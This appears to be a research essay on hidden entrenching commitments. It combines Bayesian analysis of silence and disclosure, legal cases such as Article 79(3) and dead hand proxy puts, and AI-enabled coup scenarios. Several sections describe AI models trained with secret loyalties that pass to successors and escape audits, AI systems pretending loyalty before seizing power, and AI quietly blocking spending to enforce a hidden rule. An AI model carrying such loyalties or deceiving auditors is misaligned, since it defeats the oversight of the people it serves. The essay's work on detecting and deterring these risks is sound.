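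AI companies replace their models often, so a loyalty that existed in only one model would not last long. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the loyalty might outlive the model. Suppose AI systems have taken over research and development at a leading company and openly obey its chief executive. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors to be loyal as well, and eventually an army buys robots from the company. The army tests them carefully and finds nothing wrong. It may have needed to start checking years before, when the loyalty existed only in systems the company used internally.

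An entrenching commitment can work even if only the chief executive knows about it. Today, giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would take many skilled people, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do without anyone noticing. Suppose each person involved independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that someone reports it is then about 60 per cent with 18 people and about 10 per cent with two. Automation could therefore lower d, the probability of exposure, from 0.6 to 0.1 just by reducing the number of people involved.

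The companies have already automated part of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own disclosures. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share of research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Staff review less than 0.01 per cent of what the AI agents do, and other AI systems monitor most of the rest.

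However, people still set the direction of research and decide whether to take the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. A chief executive who wanted to plant a loyalty in a model in 2026 would still have to get it past other people at the company. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will become able to develop its own successors without human involvement.

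The idea that hidden goals would pass from one generation of AI to the next is a forecast. Pistillo and colleagues predict a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with unintended goals build successors that share them. A loyalty instilled deliberately could be passed on in the same way. *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise offers scenarios, which it says depend on AI much more advanced than existed in 2025.

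So far, researchers have demonstrated only narrow secret loyalties, which they trained into models whose parameters anyone can download. These loyalties escaped audits that relied only on the models' inputs and outputs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broader ones. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, considered simple hidden behaviours with a trigger already feasible. They thought that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might acquire them in the near future.

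Passing on a loyalty is also less reliable than storing a value. Error correction works on exact copies, and a newly trained model is not a copy of its predecessor. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of passing the loyalty on, the loyalty would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five generations and a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Loyal systems could improve these odds by checking their successors and trying again when the loyalty had not carried over, but the extra work would give other people more chances to notice.

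The principal also has to solve the alignment problem, at least for his own purposes, and could wrongly believe that he had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a coup staged with AI systems that are only pretending to be loyal. It might well succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. This risk might put off a cautious person but not a reckless one.

They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not get enough access to the model and its training data. They do not claim that secret loyalties will necessarily become harder to find, since detection methods will improve too.

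### The defenders' advantages

Kwon and colleagues think defenders can make use of the fact that a secret loyalty has a principal. The plausible principals are mainly governments, the heads of AI companies, and employees with access to training, so an auditor can list them and look for signs of loyalty to each. Hidden goals that arose by accident in training are harder to search for because they could be almost anything.

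A person also has to start the process by asking for the loyalty, probably in ordinary language and on a system that keeps records, even if the loyalty later passes through ten generations without human help. Monitoring the few people who could give such an order is easier than understanding everything that thousands of AI agents are doing. But the people best placed to give it may also be able to delete the records, which is one reason *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that holds even against a company's senior executives.

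A principal who has corrupted one company's models has probably not corrupted its competitors' models. A government can therefore use models from several companies to check one another's work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy from several suppliers and get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Such cross-checking would help less against accidental hidden goals, because companies that train their models in similar ways may all make the same mistake.

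Discovering a loyalty can also do more lasting good than discovering an accidental goal. If engineers remove a goal that arose by accident, the next round of training may produce another for the same reasons. If they trace a loyalty to the employee who planted it, the company can dismiss him and train a new model with more confidence. A foreign intelligence service is harder to stop, since it can recruit someone else or break in again.

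Unlike a training process, people can also be deterred. An executive could lose his career, his fortune and his liberty. The threat can deter him only if he knows about it, so defenders should publicise the penalties and the fact that audits take place. They may want to keep the tests themselves secret so that nobody can prepare a model to pass them.

These advantages make secret loyalties easier to guard against than accidental hidden goals, but still not easy. A human attacker can study the defenders' methods and adapt to them. Several of the advantages would also disappear if one company pulled far ahead and its models were secretly loyal to its chief executive. No other company's models would be good enough to check its work, and the chief executive might control the records, the auditors' access and any internal investigation. The defenders have a better chance while the work still takes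 enough people that one of them is likely to talk.

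## Entrenchment that has to be public

An entrencher who relies on people to enforce a rule has to tell them what the rule is. The founder of the religious order can keep his rule secret because AI systems control the money. If he had relied on treasurers instead, each would have had to learn which changes to the creed not to fund and teach his successor, because a treasurer who didn't know the rule would pay for the forbidden changes. After fifty years several people would know the rule, and any of them might tell the abbot.

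### A clause that parliament cannot repeal

The German parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, the country's constitution since 1949, by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. But under Article 79(3), no majority may abolish the division of the country into states or end the states' basic role in federal lawmaking. The clause also protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

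The clause needs people to apply it. Suppose two-thirds of both chambers vote to abolish the states. The federal president can refuse to sign the amendment. If he signs, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can take it to the Federal Constitutional Court, where eight judges compare it with Article 79(3) and can declare it void. If they do, ministers and civil servants have to disregard the amendment. Article 20 also gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

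The judges also have to decide what the clause means. In 1970 the court considered an amendment that let the authorities intercept private communications without telling the people affected or letting them go to court. Five judges found it compatible with Article 79(3) and three dissented.

If the drafters had kept the clause secret, the president would sign the amendment, the judges would find no rule against it, and the states would cease to exist. Revealing the clause the next day would change nothing, because German courts do not treat an unpublished text as part of the constitution.

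The drafters might have told only the judges about the clause. The court could then have struck down the amendment and given some other reason. But its judges serve for twelve years, and parliament chooses their successors, so the court would have had to tell each new judge the secret, including some who would have been appalled by it. A clause could stay secret this way for a while, but only because so few people would be applying it.

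Publishing the clause also deters people from trying to break it. A party that wants to abolish the states knows it will probably lose in court, so it has less reason to spend years gathering a two-thirds majority.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), by the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that legislatures should be allowed to pass ordinary statutes that their successors cannot repeal in the usual way. Most American lawyers think one legislature cannot bind the next. On either view, such a statute, too, holds only if judges enforce it against a later legislature, which they cannot do without having read it.

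Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs pointed out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politicians can also entrench themselves without changing the rules for elections or legislation. They can pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, or change who belongs to the political community. For example, a government might make it harder for trade unions to collect dues because the unions fund the opposition. The officials who apply the law must know what it requires, but not why the government wanted it, so the entrenchment may go unnoticed even though the rule is public.

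### A loan that protects directors

The "dead hand" proxy put, a term in some company loans, entrenches a board of directors partly by deterring challengers. In a proxy contest, a dissident shareholder nominates rival board candidates and asks other shareholders to vote for them. A proxy put lets the lender demand immediate repayment if dissidents win a majority of the seats within a set period.

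Griffith and Reisel (2017) explain in *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* that under an ordinary proxy put, the old board can prevent a default by approving the new directors, which only means confirming that they are qualified. The dead hand version takes that power away. Anyone who joins the board through an actual or threatened proxy contest counts as a dissident even if the old directors approve of them, and only the lender can waive the default.

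The leading case concerned Healthways, an American company whose 2010 loan agreement had an ordinary proxy put. On 31 May 2012 its shareholders voted overwhelmingly, against the board's wishes, for a change that would let them replace the directors faster. Eight days later the board signed a new agreement for $400 million of credit that contained a dead hand put. In 2014 North Tide Capital, which owned 11 per cent of the shares, threatened a proxy contest and obtained three of the eleven seats. Three more dissidents would have made a majority and triggered the put.

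In *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine, et al* (2014), a pension fund that held shares in the company sued its directors and the lender, SunTrust, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The company argued that the suit was premature. Its lawyer listed everything that still had to happen before the loan came due, ending with the lenders' decision to enforce the put. The judge, Travis Laster, compared the put to a piece of artillery on a hill above a town. Somebody has to load and fire it before a shell can land, but the people below change their behaviour because it is there. The fund's lawyer gave the example of a challenger who wanted four board seats but might run for only two.

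Laster let the case proceed. He reasoned that the put was already affecting decisions about whether to run a contest and how to negotiate for seats. The best deterrent, he said, is one the other side already knows about, and "if the deterrent is actually used, it has failed its purpose." He did not decide whether the directors had done anything wrong, and he later complained that people misread his ruling as a finding of liability.

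If challengers and shareholders had not known about the put, it could not have kept the directors in their seats. A challenger would have run a full set of candidates, the shareholders would have elected them, and the lender could then have demanded repayment. That would have hurt the company without saving the old directors, much as a secret doomsday machine would punish an attack without preventing it.

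A secret put could still have protected the old board's policies. Griffith and Reisel note that a lender can respond to the default by waiving it, renegotiating the loan or demanding repayment. The lender might offer to waive the default if the new directors drop a plan to borrow more. That pressure begins after the election, so it works even if the new directors had not known about the put beforehand.

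### Public but unread

The Healthways put was public in the legal sense. American companies with publicly traded shares must file important loan agreements with the securities regulator, and Healthways' lawyer said this one had been on the public record for about two years. But few shareholders read the definitions in a loan agreement. Griffith and Reisel searched company filings for the wording and found more than 2,700 dead hand puts in loan agreements from 1994 to 2014. Over that period the share of loans with one rose from 0.24 per cent to over 16 per cent.

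Even directors could miss such terms. At a May 2015 hearing on the parties' settlement, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2015) said it often saw boards that did not seem to know their own companies' contracts contained them. Healthways and SunTrust removed the put, and Healthways agreed that for the next three years it would alert its board to similar terms in large contracts.

A board that does know about its put can stay quiet until a challenger appears, because a proxy contest is slow and public and leaves time for a warning. In a contest that reached the same court in 2009, the drug company Amylin warned its shareholders of dire financial consequences if the dissidents won, since it might have had to repay $915 million of debt with only $817 million in cash. Amylin's shareholders could look up the contract, whereas a government that revealed a retaliation system in the middle of a crisis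 would struggle to prove that the system existed.

Keeping the put quiet also protects it from lawsuits. Laster noticed that if courts dismissed early challenges as premature, the time limit for suing might expire before anybody could bring a case. The fund's lawyer said that shareholders would "always be too early until they're too late." An entrenching term could then become impossible to challenge just because nobody had read it in time.

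For a while lawyers had a financial reason to read these contracts. After the 2014 ruling they sued or threatened to sue many companies with dead hand puts, hoping to collect fees for getting the puts removed. The court came to question how much a company gained from losing its put when no proxy contest was expected, and compared some of the later cases to chaining up "a toothless bulldog", according to the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson's article *Dead Hand Proxy Puts Face Continued Scrutiny*. In October 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a fee of only $128,000 in one case. The blog post *Delaware Supreme Court Reduces Incentive for Plaintiff Firms to Pursue Healthways-Type Complaints* (2015) predicted that this would discourage further suits.

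### Do the puts harm shareholders?

Griffith and Reisel doubted that the puts deserved this treatment. They argued that if the puts entrench bad managers, a ruling that restricts the puts should raise the share prices of companies that have them. They tested this on three rulings by the Delaware court.

After the first ruling, in 2009, share prices fell for companies both with and without dead hand puts, and the financial crisis makes the result hard to interpret. After the second, in 2013, companies with the puts did worse than the others, the opposite of what the entrenchment theory predicts. Among companies that activist investors had targeted, the effect went the other way, but it was weak and disappeared when Griffith and Reisel also controlled for where companies were incorporated. The Healthways ruling should have been the best test because it dealt directly with the dead hand feature,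 but they found no clear difference between companies with and without the puts.

They also found that lenders charged companies with a dead hand about 0.09 percentage points less interest on average, and up to half a percentage point less after adjusting for other differences between the loans. On $400 million of debt, that would save a company between $364,000 and $2 million a year. They suggest that shareholders may not value their votes much, or may be glad to have lenders screen out destructive challengers.

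This is reasonable evidence that the puts do not greatly harm shareholders, but weaker evidence that they do not entrench directors, because a share price can respond to a term only if investors know which companies have it. The 2013 result suggests that some investors did know, but it is one result out of three, and companies with the puts tended to be smaller than the rest. The lower interest rates are easier to explain, because the lender has to enforce the put and so certainly knows about it.

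### Agreements between great powers

The largest commitments would need governments to cooperate. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes in its strongest claim that most of the major powers agree to the lock-in, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect reaching agreement to be a much larger obstacle than the cost.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a smaller deal, between the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose each cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, because winning would multiply that amount by 100 and losing would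 divide it by 100. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, so either should accept it unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent.

Whichever side pulled ahead would be tempted to break the deal. One remedy Forethought considers is for the two powers to grow in step and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough to notice cheating. Cold War nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections. An agreement on this scale would involve inspectors, officers and engineers on both sides, and other powers would notice the two rivals opening their facilities to each other.

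Two governments could still keep some of the terms from their own citizens, and AI might make that easier. Forethought suggests that an AI system could verify compliance without revealing other secrets, and enforce the terms even against the side that built it. The governments would then need fewer human inspectors, although each would still want its own experts to examine the system before trusting it.

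An open agreement might also entrench something that nobody had announced. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a group does not have to decide at the start which values to fix. It could first make society very stable and settle on its values over the following centuries. So the major powers might publicly create an institution to ban certain weapons, and whoever later controlled it might use it to protect a creed.

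### Loyalty declared in the open

Leaders may not need to hide that their AI systems are loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a popular president who announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put his directives first, and only minimally check whether those directives are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it.

A secret loyalty has to get past the people who test the system, but the president's plan is public, so it has to get past people who know exactly what he is doing, such as judges who could block it. He needs many of them to give way, but only once, because after the machines have replaced the civil servants, he no longer depends on officials who might resign or refuse an order.

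Openness about the machines' loyalty may even help the president. An official who knows that the machines will obey him may not bother to refuse an order, because refusing would achieve little. Declared loyalty then deters resistance as well as making it ineffective. Secret loyalty cannot deter anyone this way, but people who don't know about it have no reason to organise against it while they still can.

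*AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a hypothetical case that is neither declared nor secret. During a military crisis, a government hurries to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Nobody has lied about the robots, but it is unclear what they would do if the head of state gave an illegal order, and in some circumstances they would carry it out. An auditor looking for a concealed instruction would not find one, because the danger comes from the failure to settle publicly which authority has priority.

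### How many people have to cooperate

Whether an entrenching commitment can stay hidden depends mostly on how many independent people must knowingly cooperate to make it last. Any of them may refuse or reveal the commitment.

People count towards this number only if they need to know what they are enforcing. A bank clerk who makes a payment for the religious order doesn't need to know its creed, but a judge who strikes down an amendment has to know which rule it breaks. People count for less if they are not independent. Ten officers who owe their careers to the same general are less likely to expose him than ten judges chosen by rival parties.

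The number of people a commitment needs can differ between setting it up and keeping it going. Article 79(3) needed a constitutional assembly at the start and has needed judges and officials ever since. The president's openly loyal machines need many people to accept them at first and very few afterwards. A dead hand put needs only a lender and a board to agree to it, and only the lender to enforce it. But it keeps directors in office only if challengers and shareholders also know about it. When a commitment works partly by deterrence, the people it is meant to deter must therefore know about it, as well as the people who enforce it.

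Automation could lower the number by taking over work that people now have to understand and agree to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many regimes have fallen because essential supporters, such as the army, joined a coup or declined to stop one. A regime could not fall this way if AI systems aligned with its goals did those jobs.

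Automation could even make a secret version of Article 79(3) work. Suppose a government used AI systems to approve all public spending, and somebody had secretly trained them to protect the states. If parliament abolished the states, the systems could find technical faults in every payment needed to carry out the abolition. Officials would see the delays and might eventually suspect a pattern, but the clause could work without any judge or civil servant knowing about it.

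A government would first have to put those systems in charge of spending, and it could hardly do that without ministers, auditors and suppliers knowing. They would have good reason to ask who could change the systems' instructions, even if the government had no plan to entrench anything. Once the systems were in place, somebody with access could add a hidden rule without the cooperation of the people the systems had replaced.

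## What silence tells an outside observer

The public hears nothing whether or not somebody has added a hidden rule to the AI systems that approve a government's spending. What an observer can conclude from this silence depends on how likely the owner of a commitment would have been to announce it.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let P(E) be the probability that the observer gave to the commitment's existence before taking the silence into account, and let a be the chance that the owner of an existing commitment would have announced it by now. Assume for the moment that nobody announces a commitment that does not exist. Given silence, the probability that the commitment exists is

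P(E | silence) = P(E)(1 − a) / [P(E)(1 − a) + 1 − P(E)].

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has built a retaliation machine, and a 90 per cent chance that the state would announce the machine if it had one. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 would have a machine. Of those, 180 would announce it and 20 would stay silent, as would the 800 states without one. Only 20 of the 820 silent states would have a machine, so silence lowers the probability from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

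Now suppose the observer assigns the same 20 per cent probability to an entrenching commitment, but thinks its owner would announce it only 2 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, 196 of the 200 owners would stay silent. They make up 196 of the 996 silent cases, so the probability falls only to about 19.7 per cent.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such a signal should not change anybody's mind. Silence about entrenchment is almost neutral, so an observer who had good reason to suspect entrenchment should still suspect it.

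Long silence does not help the observer much either. If an entrencher had an independent 2 per cent chance of announcing each year, twenty silent years would lower the probability from 20 to about 14 per cent. But an entrencher with a good reason to keep quiet one year usually has the same reason the next, so twenty silent years are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Why owners disclose what they are proud of

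The 90 per cent was an assumption, but an argument economists call unraveling explains why the true figure might be that high or higher.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

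Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always tell the buyer everything, so he will say less only if that leaves the buyer expecting at least the true quality. But a rational buyer's expectations are correct on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since the salesman never lets them be too low, they are always right, and he gains nothing by concealing facts.

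In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the argument to military strength, resolve and the credibility of commitments. Suppose five states would retaliate with probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and an attacker does not know which is which. If all five are silent, the attacker assumes the average of 50 per cent for each. The state at 90 per cent does better by proving how likely it is to retaliate. The average of the other four is then 40 per cent, so the state at 70 per cent does the same. This continues until only the weakest state is silent, and the attacker knows that its probability is 10 per cent.

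### Where the argument breaks down

In practice, many sellers stay silent about products that are far from the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, lists eight assumptions behind unraveling. They include that disclosure costs nothing, that quality has a single dimension, that buyers value any improvement, and that buyers know the range of qualities available and draw the right conclusion from silence. Buyers must also be able to check what the seller discloses. Milgrom acknowledges that in his version they must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

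For a clandestine capability, the assumption that fails most clearly is that disclosure carries no penalty. Suppose that proving its strength helps the enemy find countermeasures, a penalty equivalent to losing 25 percentage points of deterrence for each of the five states. The states at 90 and 70 per cent still disclose. The state at 50 per cent stays silent because disclosing would leave it with the equivalent of 25, while an attacker who sees three silent states assumes an average of 30 for each. The silent states now include one that would retaliate half the time as well as one that would hardly ever do so. If the owner can prove the capability's strength without revealing the method, the penalty shrinks and the argument largely holds again.

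Military strength also has more than one dimension, because a weapon may be evidence of its owner's intentions. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small power can let in inspectors who will establish without error whether it is armed, but they can't establish whether its leader would pass the weapons to terrorists.

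Suppose the large power would gain 5 from attacking, but would also lose 30 if the small power was armed. If it left the weapons in place, it would lose 5 if the small power's leader was responsible and 60 if he was reckless. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is reckless, it expects to lose 10.5 by leaving an armed opponent alone and 25 by attacking, so it does not attack. But if it took the disclosure of the weapons as a sign of recklessness and raised its estimate above about 36 per cent, it would attack. The small power might therefore hide weapons that would otherwise have protected it.

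Baliga and Sjöström find that their model always has an equilibrium in which the small power never reveals whether it is armed and another in which it always does. An observer has to know which equilibrium applies before concluding anything from silence. Ending the silence can also do harm, because an unarmed state that inspections would expose to attack has more reason to acquire weapons than one that can rely on its enemy's doubts.

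Entrenchment fails a more basic condition, because a party that reveals an entrenching commitment before it is irreversible usually loses if others believe it. The table compares deterrent and entrenching commitments.

| Condition for unraveling | Clandestine deterrent | Entrenching commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gains if others believe it exists | Yes, unless they respond with countermeasures | Usually not until opponents can no longer undo it |
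| Disclosure is free | No, because it may reveal the method | No, because it may lead opponents to stop the project |
| Others can check the disclosure | Often, through a demonstration | They may be able to check that a commitment exists, but rarely that none does |
| Others know what might exist | Only if they have thought of such a weapon | Only if they have thought of such a commitment |

Unraveling might still work in reverse if AI companies could easily prove that their models have no secret loyalty. Every innocent company would want customers to know this and would offer the proof, so customers would infer that the remaining companies' models had a secret loyalty. But it is hard to prove that one is absent.

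Even if a reliable audit existed, innocent companies might refuse it to protect trade secrets. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have a secretly loyal model and all of those companies refuse the audit. If half of the innocent companies also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a secret loyalty only to 33 per cent. If one innocent company in ten refuses, it rises to 71 per cent. An audit that protects trade secrets would give innocent companies less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a secret loyalty.

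Companies might have other innocent reasons for silence. Dranove and Jin explain that every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. An AI company with unusually clean models might likewise say little about secret loyalties for fear that customers would distrust AI in general. It might also worry that publishing a good result this year would lead people to expect one every year.

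Observers do not always draw the right conclusion from silence, even in simple cases. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough about the withheld information. Buyers may get such feedback from repeated purchases, but an outsider who wrongly trusts a hidden entrenchment may never discover the mistake.

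### Bluffs and denials

The analysis so far assumes that no state lies, but a state without a retaliation machine has reason to bluff. The next table keeps the 20 per cent prior and the 90 per cent chance that a state with a machine announces it, and varies how often states without a machine claim to have one.

| Share of states without a machine that claim one | Chance it exists if announced | Chance it exists if not announced |
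|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 31% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

Bluffing makes announcements less believable. It also makes silence less reassuring, because fewer states without machines stay silent. In the last row, states with and without machines behave identically, so the observer learns nothing from their behavior.

A leader can bluff without making an explicit claim. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström think he deliberately kept others guessing in both periods. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had none, somebody suggested removing all doubt. He refused because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. His bluff did not prevent the American-led invasion of 2003.

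A leader with a secret entrenching commitment benefits from denying it. Suppose an investigator asks 1,000 company heads whether their AI systems are secretly loyal to them, and for 200 of them the true answer is yes. If 4 confess, the other 196 give the same answer as the 800 who are innocent. The probability that someone who denies it is guilty is therefore 19.7 per cent, the same as for someone who stays silent. If half of the guilty confessed because they were afraid of being caught lying under oath, the probability after a denial would fall to about 11 per cent. But they would be afraid only if they thought somebody could expose the lie.

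An owner's incentives therefore depend on both the commitment's purpose and whether it exists. In the table below, "not announced" covers both silence and denial.

| | Deterrent commitment | Entrenching commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, announced | The owner gains protection if others believe the announcement, so it wants to prove it | The owner alerts opponents, so it usually waits until they can do nothing or needs people who know the rule to enforce it |
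| Exists, not announced | The owner bears the risk without the protection, unless disclosure would ruin the capability | The owner protects the project from opponents and has reason to deny it |
| Does not exist, announced | The owner gets protection without paying for a machine until somebody exposes the bluff | The supposed owner provokes opposition for nothing, unless the claim persuades opponents that resistance is hopeless |
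| Does not exist, not announced | The owner gets no protection beyond what others' doubts provide | There is nothing to hide, but the supposed owner may struggle to prove it |

If a would-be ruler announces that his control is already irreversible, observers should doubt him as they would doubt anyone else who makes a deterrent threat.

### Who helps the inspectors

The owner of a real deterrent has reason to help others verify it, because bluffers can make the same announcement. In the table of bluffs, if half of the states without a machine claim to have one, an announcement raises observers' confidence that the machine exists to only 31 per cent. Passing a test that a state without a machine could not pass would make them almost certain. The owner may therefore invite foreign experts to inspect the machine or let other states observe a launch by satellite.

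A bluffer will decline the test and probably say that the machine is too secret to show. Someone who really has a secret capability may give the same reason. Observers should be more suspicious when the claimant could have shown what the machine does without revealing how it works, and still refused.

An entrencher has reason to obstruct inspection even if he has promised to allow it. He can delay access, limit which systems auditors see, or dismiss employees who talk to them. Since an innocent company may also restrict access, the best evidence of entrenchment is often a restriction that protects no plausible trade secret, such as a rule against auditors asking who can change a system's instructions.

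An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks sets out four questions: what inspectors would need to observe, who would have to reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a breach soon enough for it to matter. A deterrer and its adversary both gain if inspectors can find out whether a commitment exists without learning the deterrer's other secrets. An entrencher does not want inspectors to find out whether the commitment exists, so better protection for its other secrets will not win its cooperation, but it will no longer be able to use those secrets as an excuse for refusing inspection.

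Grossman describes another remedy for cases where buyers cannot check quality. A seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. If bad cars break down more often, a full warranty costs their sellers more, and buyers can infer something from a seller's refusal to offer one. An AI company could promise compensation if anybody found a secret loyalty in its models. This would help if loyalties were usually discovered while the company could still pay and courts could still make it pay. But a loyalty that succeeded completely might never be discovered, and its principal might control the courts.

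### One machine and every possible machine

A deterrer has to prove that at least one working mechanism exists. Inspectors can go where the deterrer takes them, examine the mechanism and watch a test. They do not need to search the rest of the country, since a second mechanism would only strengthen the deterrent.

Somebody accused of entrenchment has to prove that no entrenching mechanism exists anywhere, and inspecting the known systems can't prove that. Suppose the abbot of the religious order asks experts to examine the AI systems that control its money, and they find that the systems will obey him. There could still be another system, perhaps in the archives, that the founder built to take over if anyone revised the creed.

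A search that finds nothing can still lower the probability that a commitment exists. Let s be the chance that the search would have found a commitment if there was one, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule works as before, with s in place of a. Starting from 20 per cent, a clean search with an s of 0.9 lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent, the same fall as from silence in the deterrent case. If an owner could have hidden the commitment in any of ten equally likely places, and inspectors examine one of them perfectly, s is only 0.1 and the probability falls only to 18.4 per cent.

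Inspectors can easily overestimate s, because they know how well they searched each place but not how many places they failed to think of. They might search a company's current models and overlook the system that trains the next ones. The owner can also choose what they see. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Likewise, an auditor who lets a company pick three of its twenty models for testing should assume that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of the three.

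### How much Perimeter should change the estimate

The Soviet Union built a retaliation system and did not announce it. The first calculation used a 90 per cent chance that a state with such a system would announce it. The Soviet case should lower that figure because it was not based on counting actual cases, although one exception is not enough to refute it.

Suppose the observer's estimate of the announcement rate carried as much weight as about ten past cases, nine announced and one secret. Adding Perimeter, which was kept secret, lowers the rate to nine in eleven, or 82 per cent, and silence then leaves a 4.3 per cent chance that a machine exists. If the observer also counts the secret American arrangements for letting commanders retaliate, the rate falls to 75 per cent and the chance rises to 5.9 per cent. An observer who relied on little more than theory should give these cases more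 weight. If that lowered the rate to 60 per cent, the chance would be about 9 per cent.

Two considerations favor the higher end of this range. Observers know of every announced deterrent but only of the secret ones that somebody disclosed, so a count of known cases makes owners seem more open than they are. Perimeter may also have been meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders, which did not require announcing it. An observer should expect less openness whenever a retaliation system would be useful to its owner for something besides deterrence.

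However, Perimeter was only one part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent, and the Soviet Union was open about having that deterrent. The 90 per cent figure is therefore more reliable for a whole deterrent than for one part of it.

Perimeter barely affects the calculation for entrenchment, which was already based on the assumption that owners almost never announce their commitments. For deterrence, a revision of a few percentage points can matter. The attacker who would gain 10 and lose 100 is deterred only if it puts the chance of a secret commitment at just over 5 per cent or higher. It would attack a silent opponent at 2.4 per cent but not at 5.9 per cent.

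## What can be found without the owner's help

An observer who learns little from silence can look for traces that a hidden commitment may leave, such as buildings, tests, people who know about it, revealing behaviour, and records of how it was made. Outsiders can photograph a building, listen to an informant or question a public chatbot without the owner's permission, but they can rarely read the owner's records.

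### Buildings and tests

Physical evidence can show that a machine exists and what it can do, but often not who or what controls it. In the 1984 Perimeter test, for example, the Americans tracked both missiles without realising that one had triggered the other's launch.

The observer also needs to know what he would see without the commitment. Suppose the abbot of the religious order suspects that the founder hid a second AI system in the archives. The system would need power, so the abbot compares the archives' electricity bills with those of a similar building. If the archives use five times as much, he has good reason to search the cellar. But if the order already runs large computers there to catalogue its manuscripts, the bills would be high either way, so he would learn nothing from them.

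Outsiders can easily photograph an AI company's data centre, but the company needs the same building to train an honest model as to train one that is secretly loyal to its chief executive. The photograph therefore should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model has a secret loyalty.

Physical evidence is more useful when entrenchment depends on force. If an army buys 50,000 robots, its suppliers and foreign governments with satellites will notice. They cannot tell whose orders the robots would follow in a constitutional crisis, but they know which systems to ask about, perhaps before the robots enter service.

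### People who know

Suppose k insiders know about a commitment, and each has a probability q of disclosing it in any given year, regardless of what the others do. Over t years there are kt chances for somebody to talk, so the secret survives with probability

(1 − q)^(kt).

If q is 1 per cent, a secret shared by 20 people has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and one shared by two people has about an 82 per cent chance. The chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent after about three and a half years for the group of 20 and about 34 years for the pair.

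A realistic q is hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. For PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, which gives a yearly probability of about 0.0004 per cent per person. He got almost the same figure for the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis, by assuming 6,700 people and 25 years. For the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, he assumed 500 people and six years and got about 0.025 per cent.

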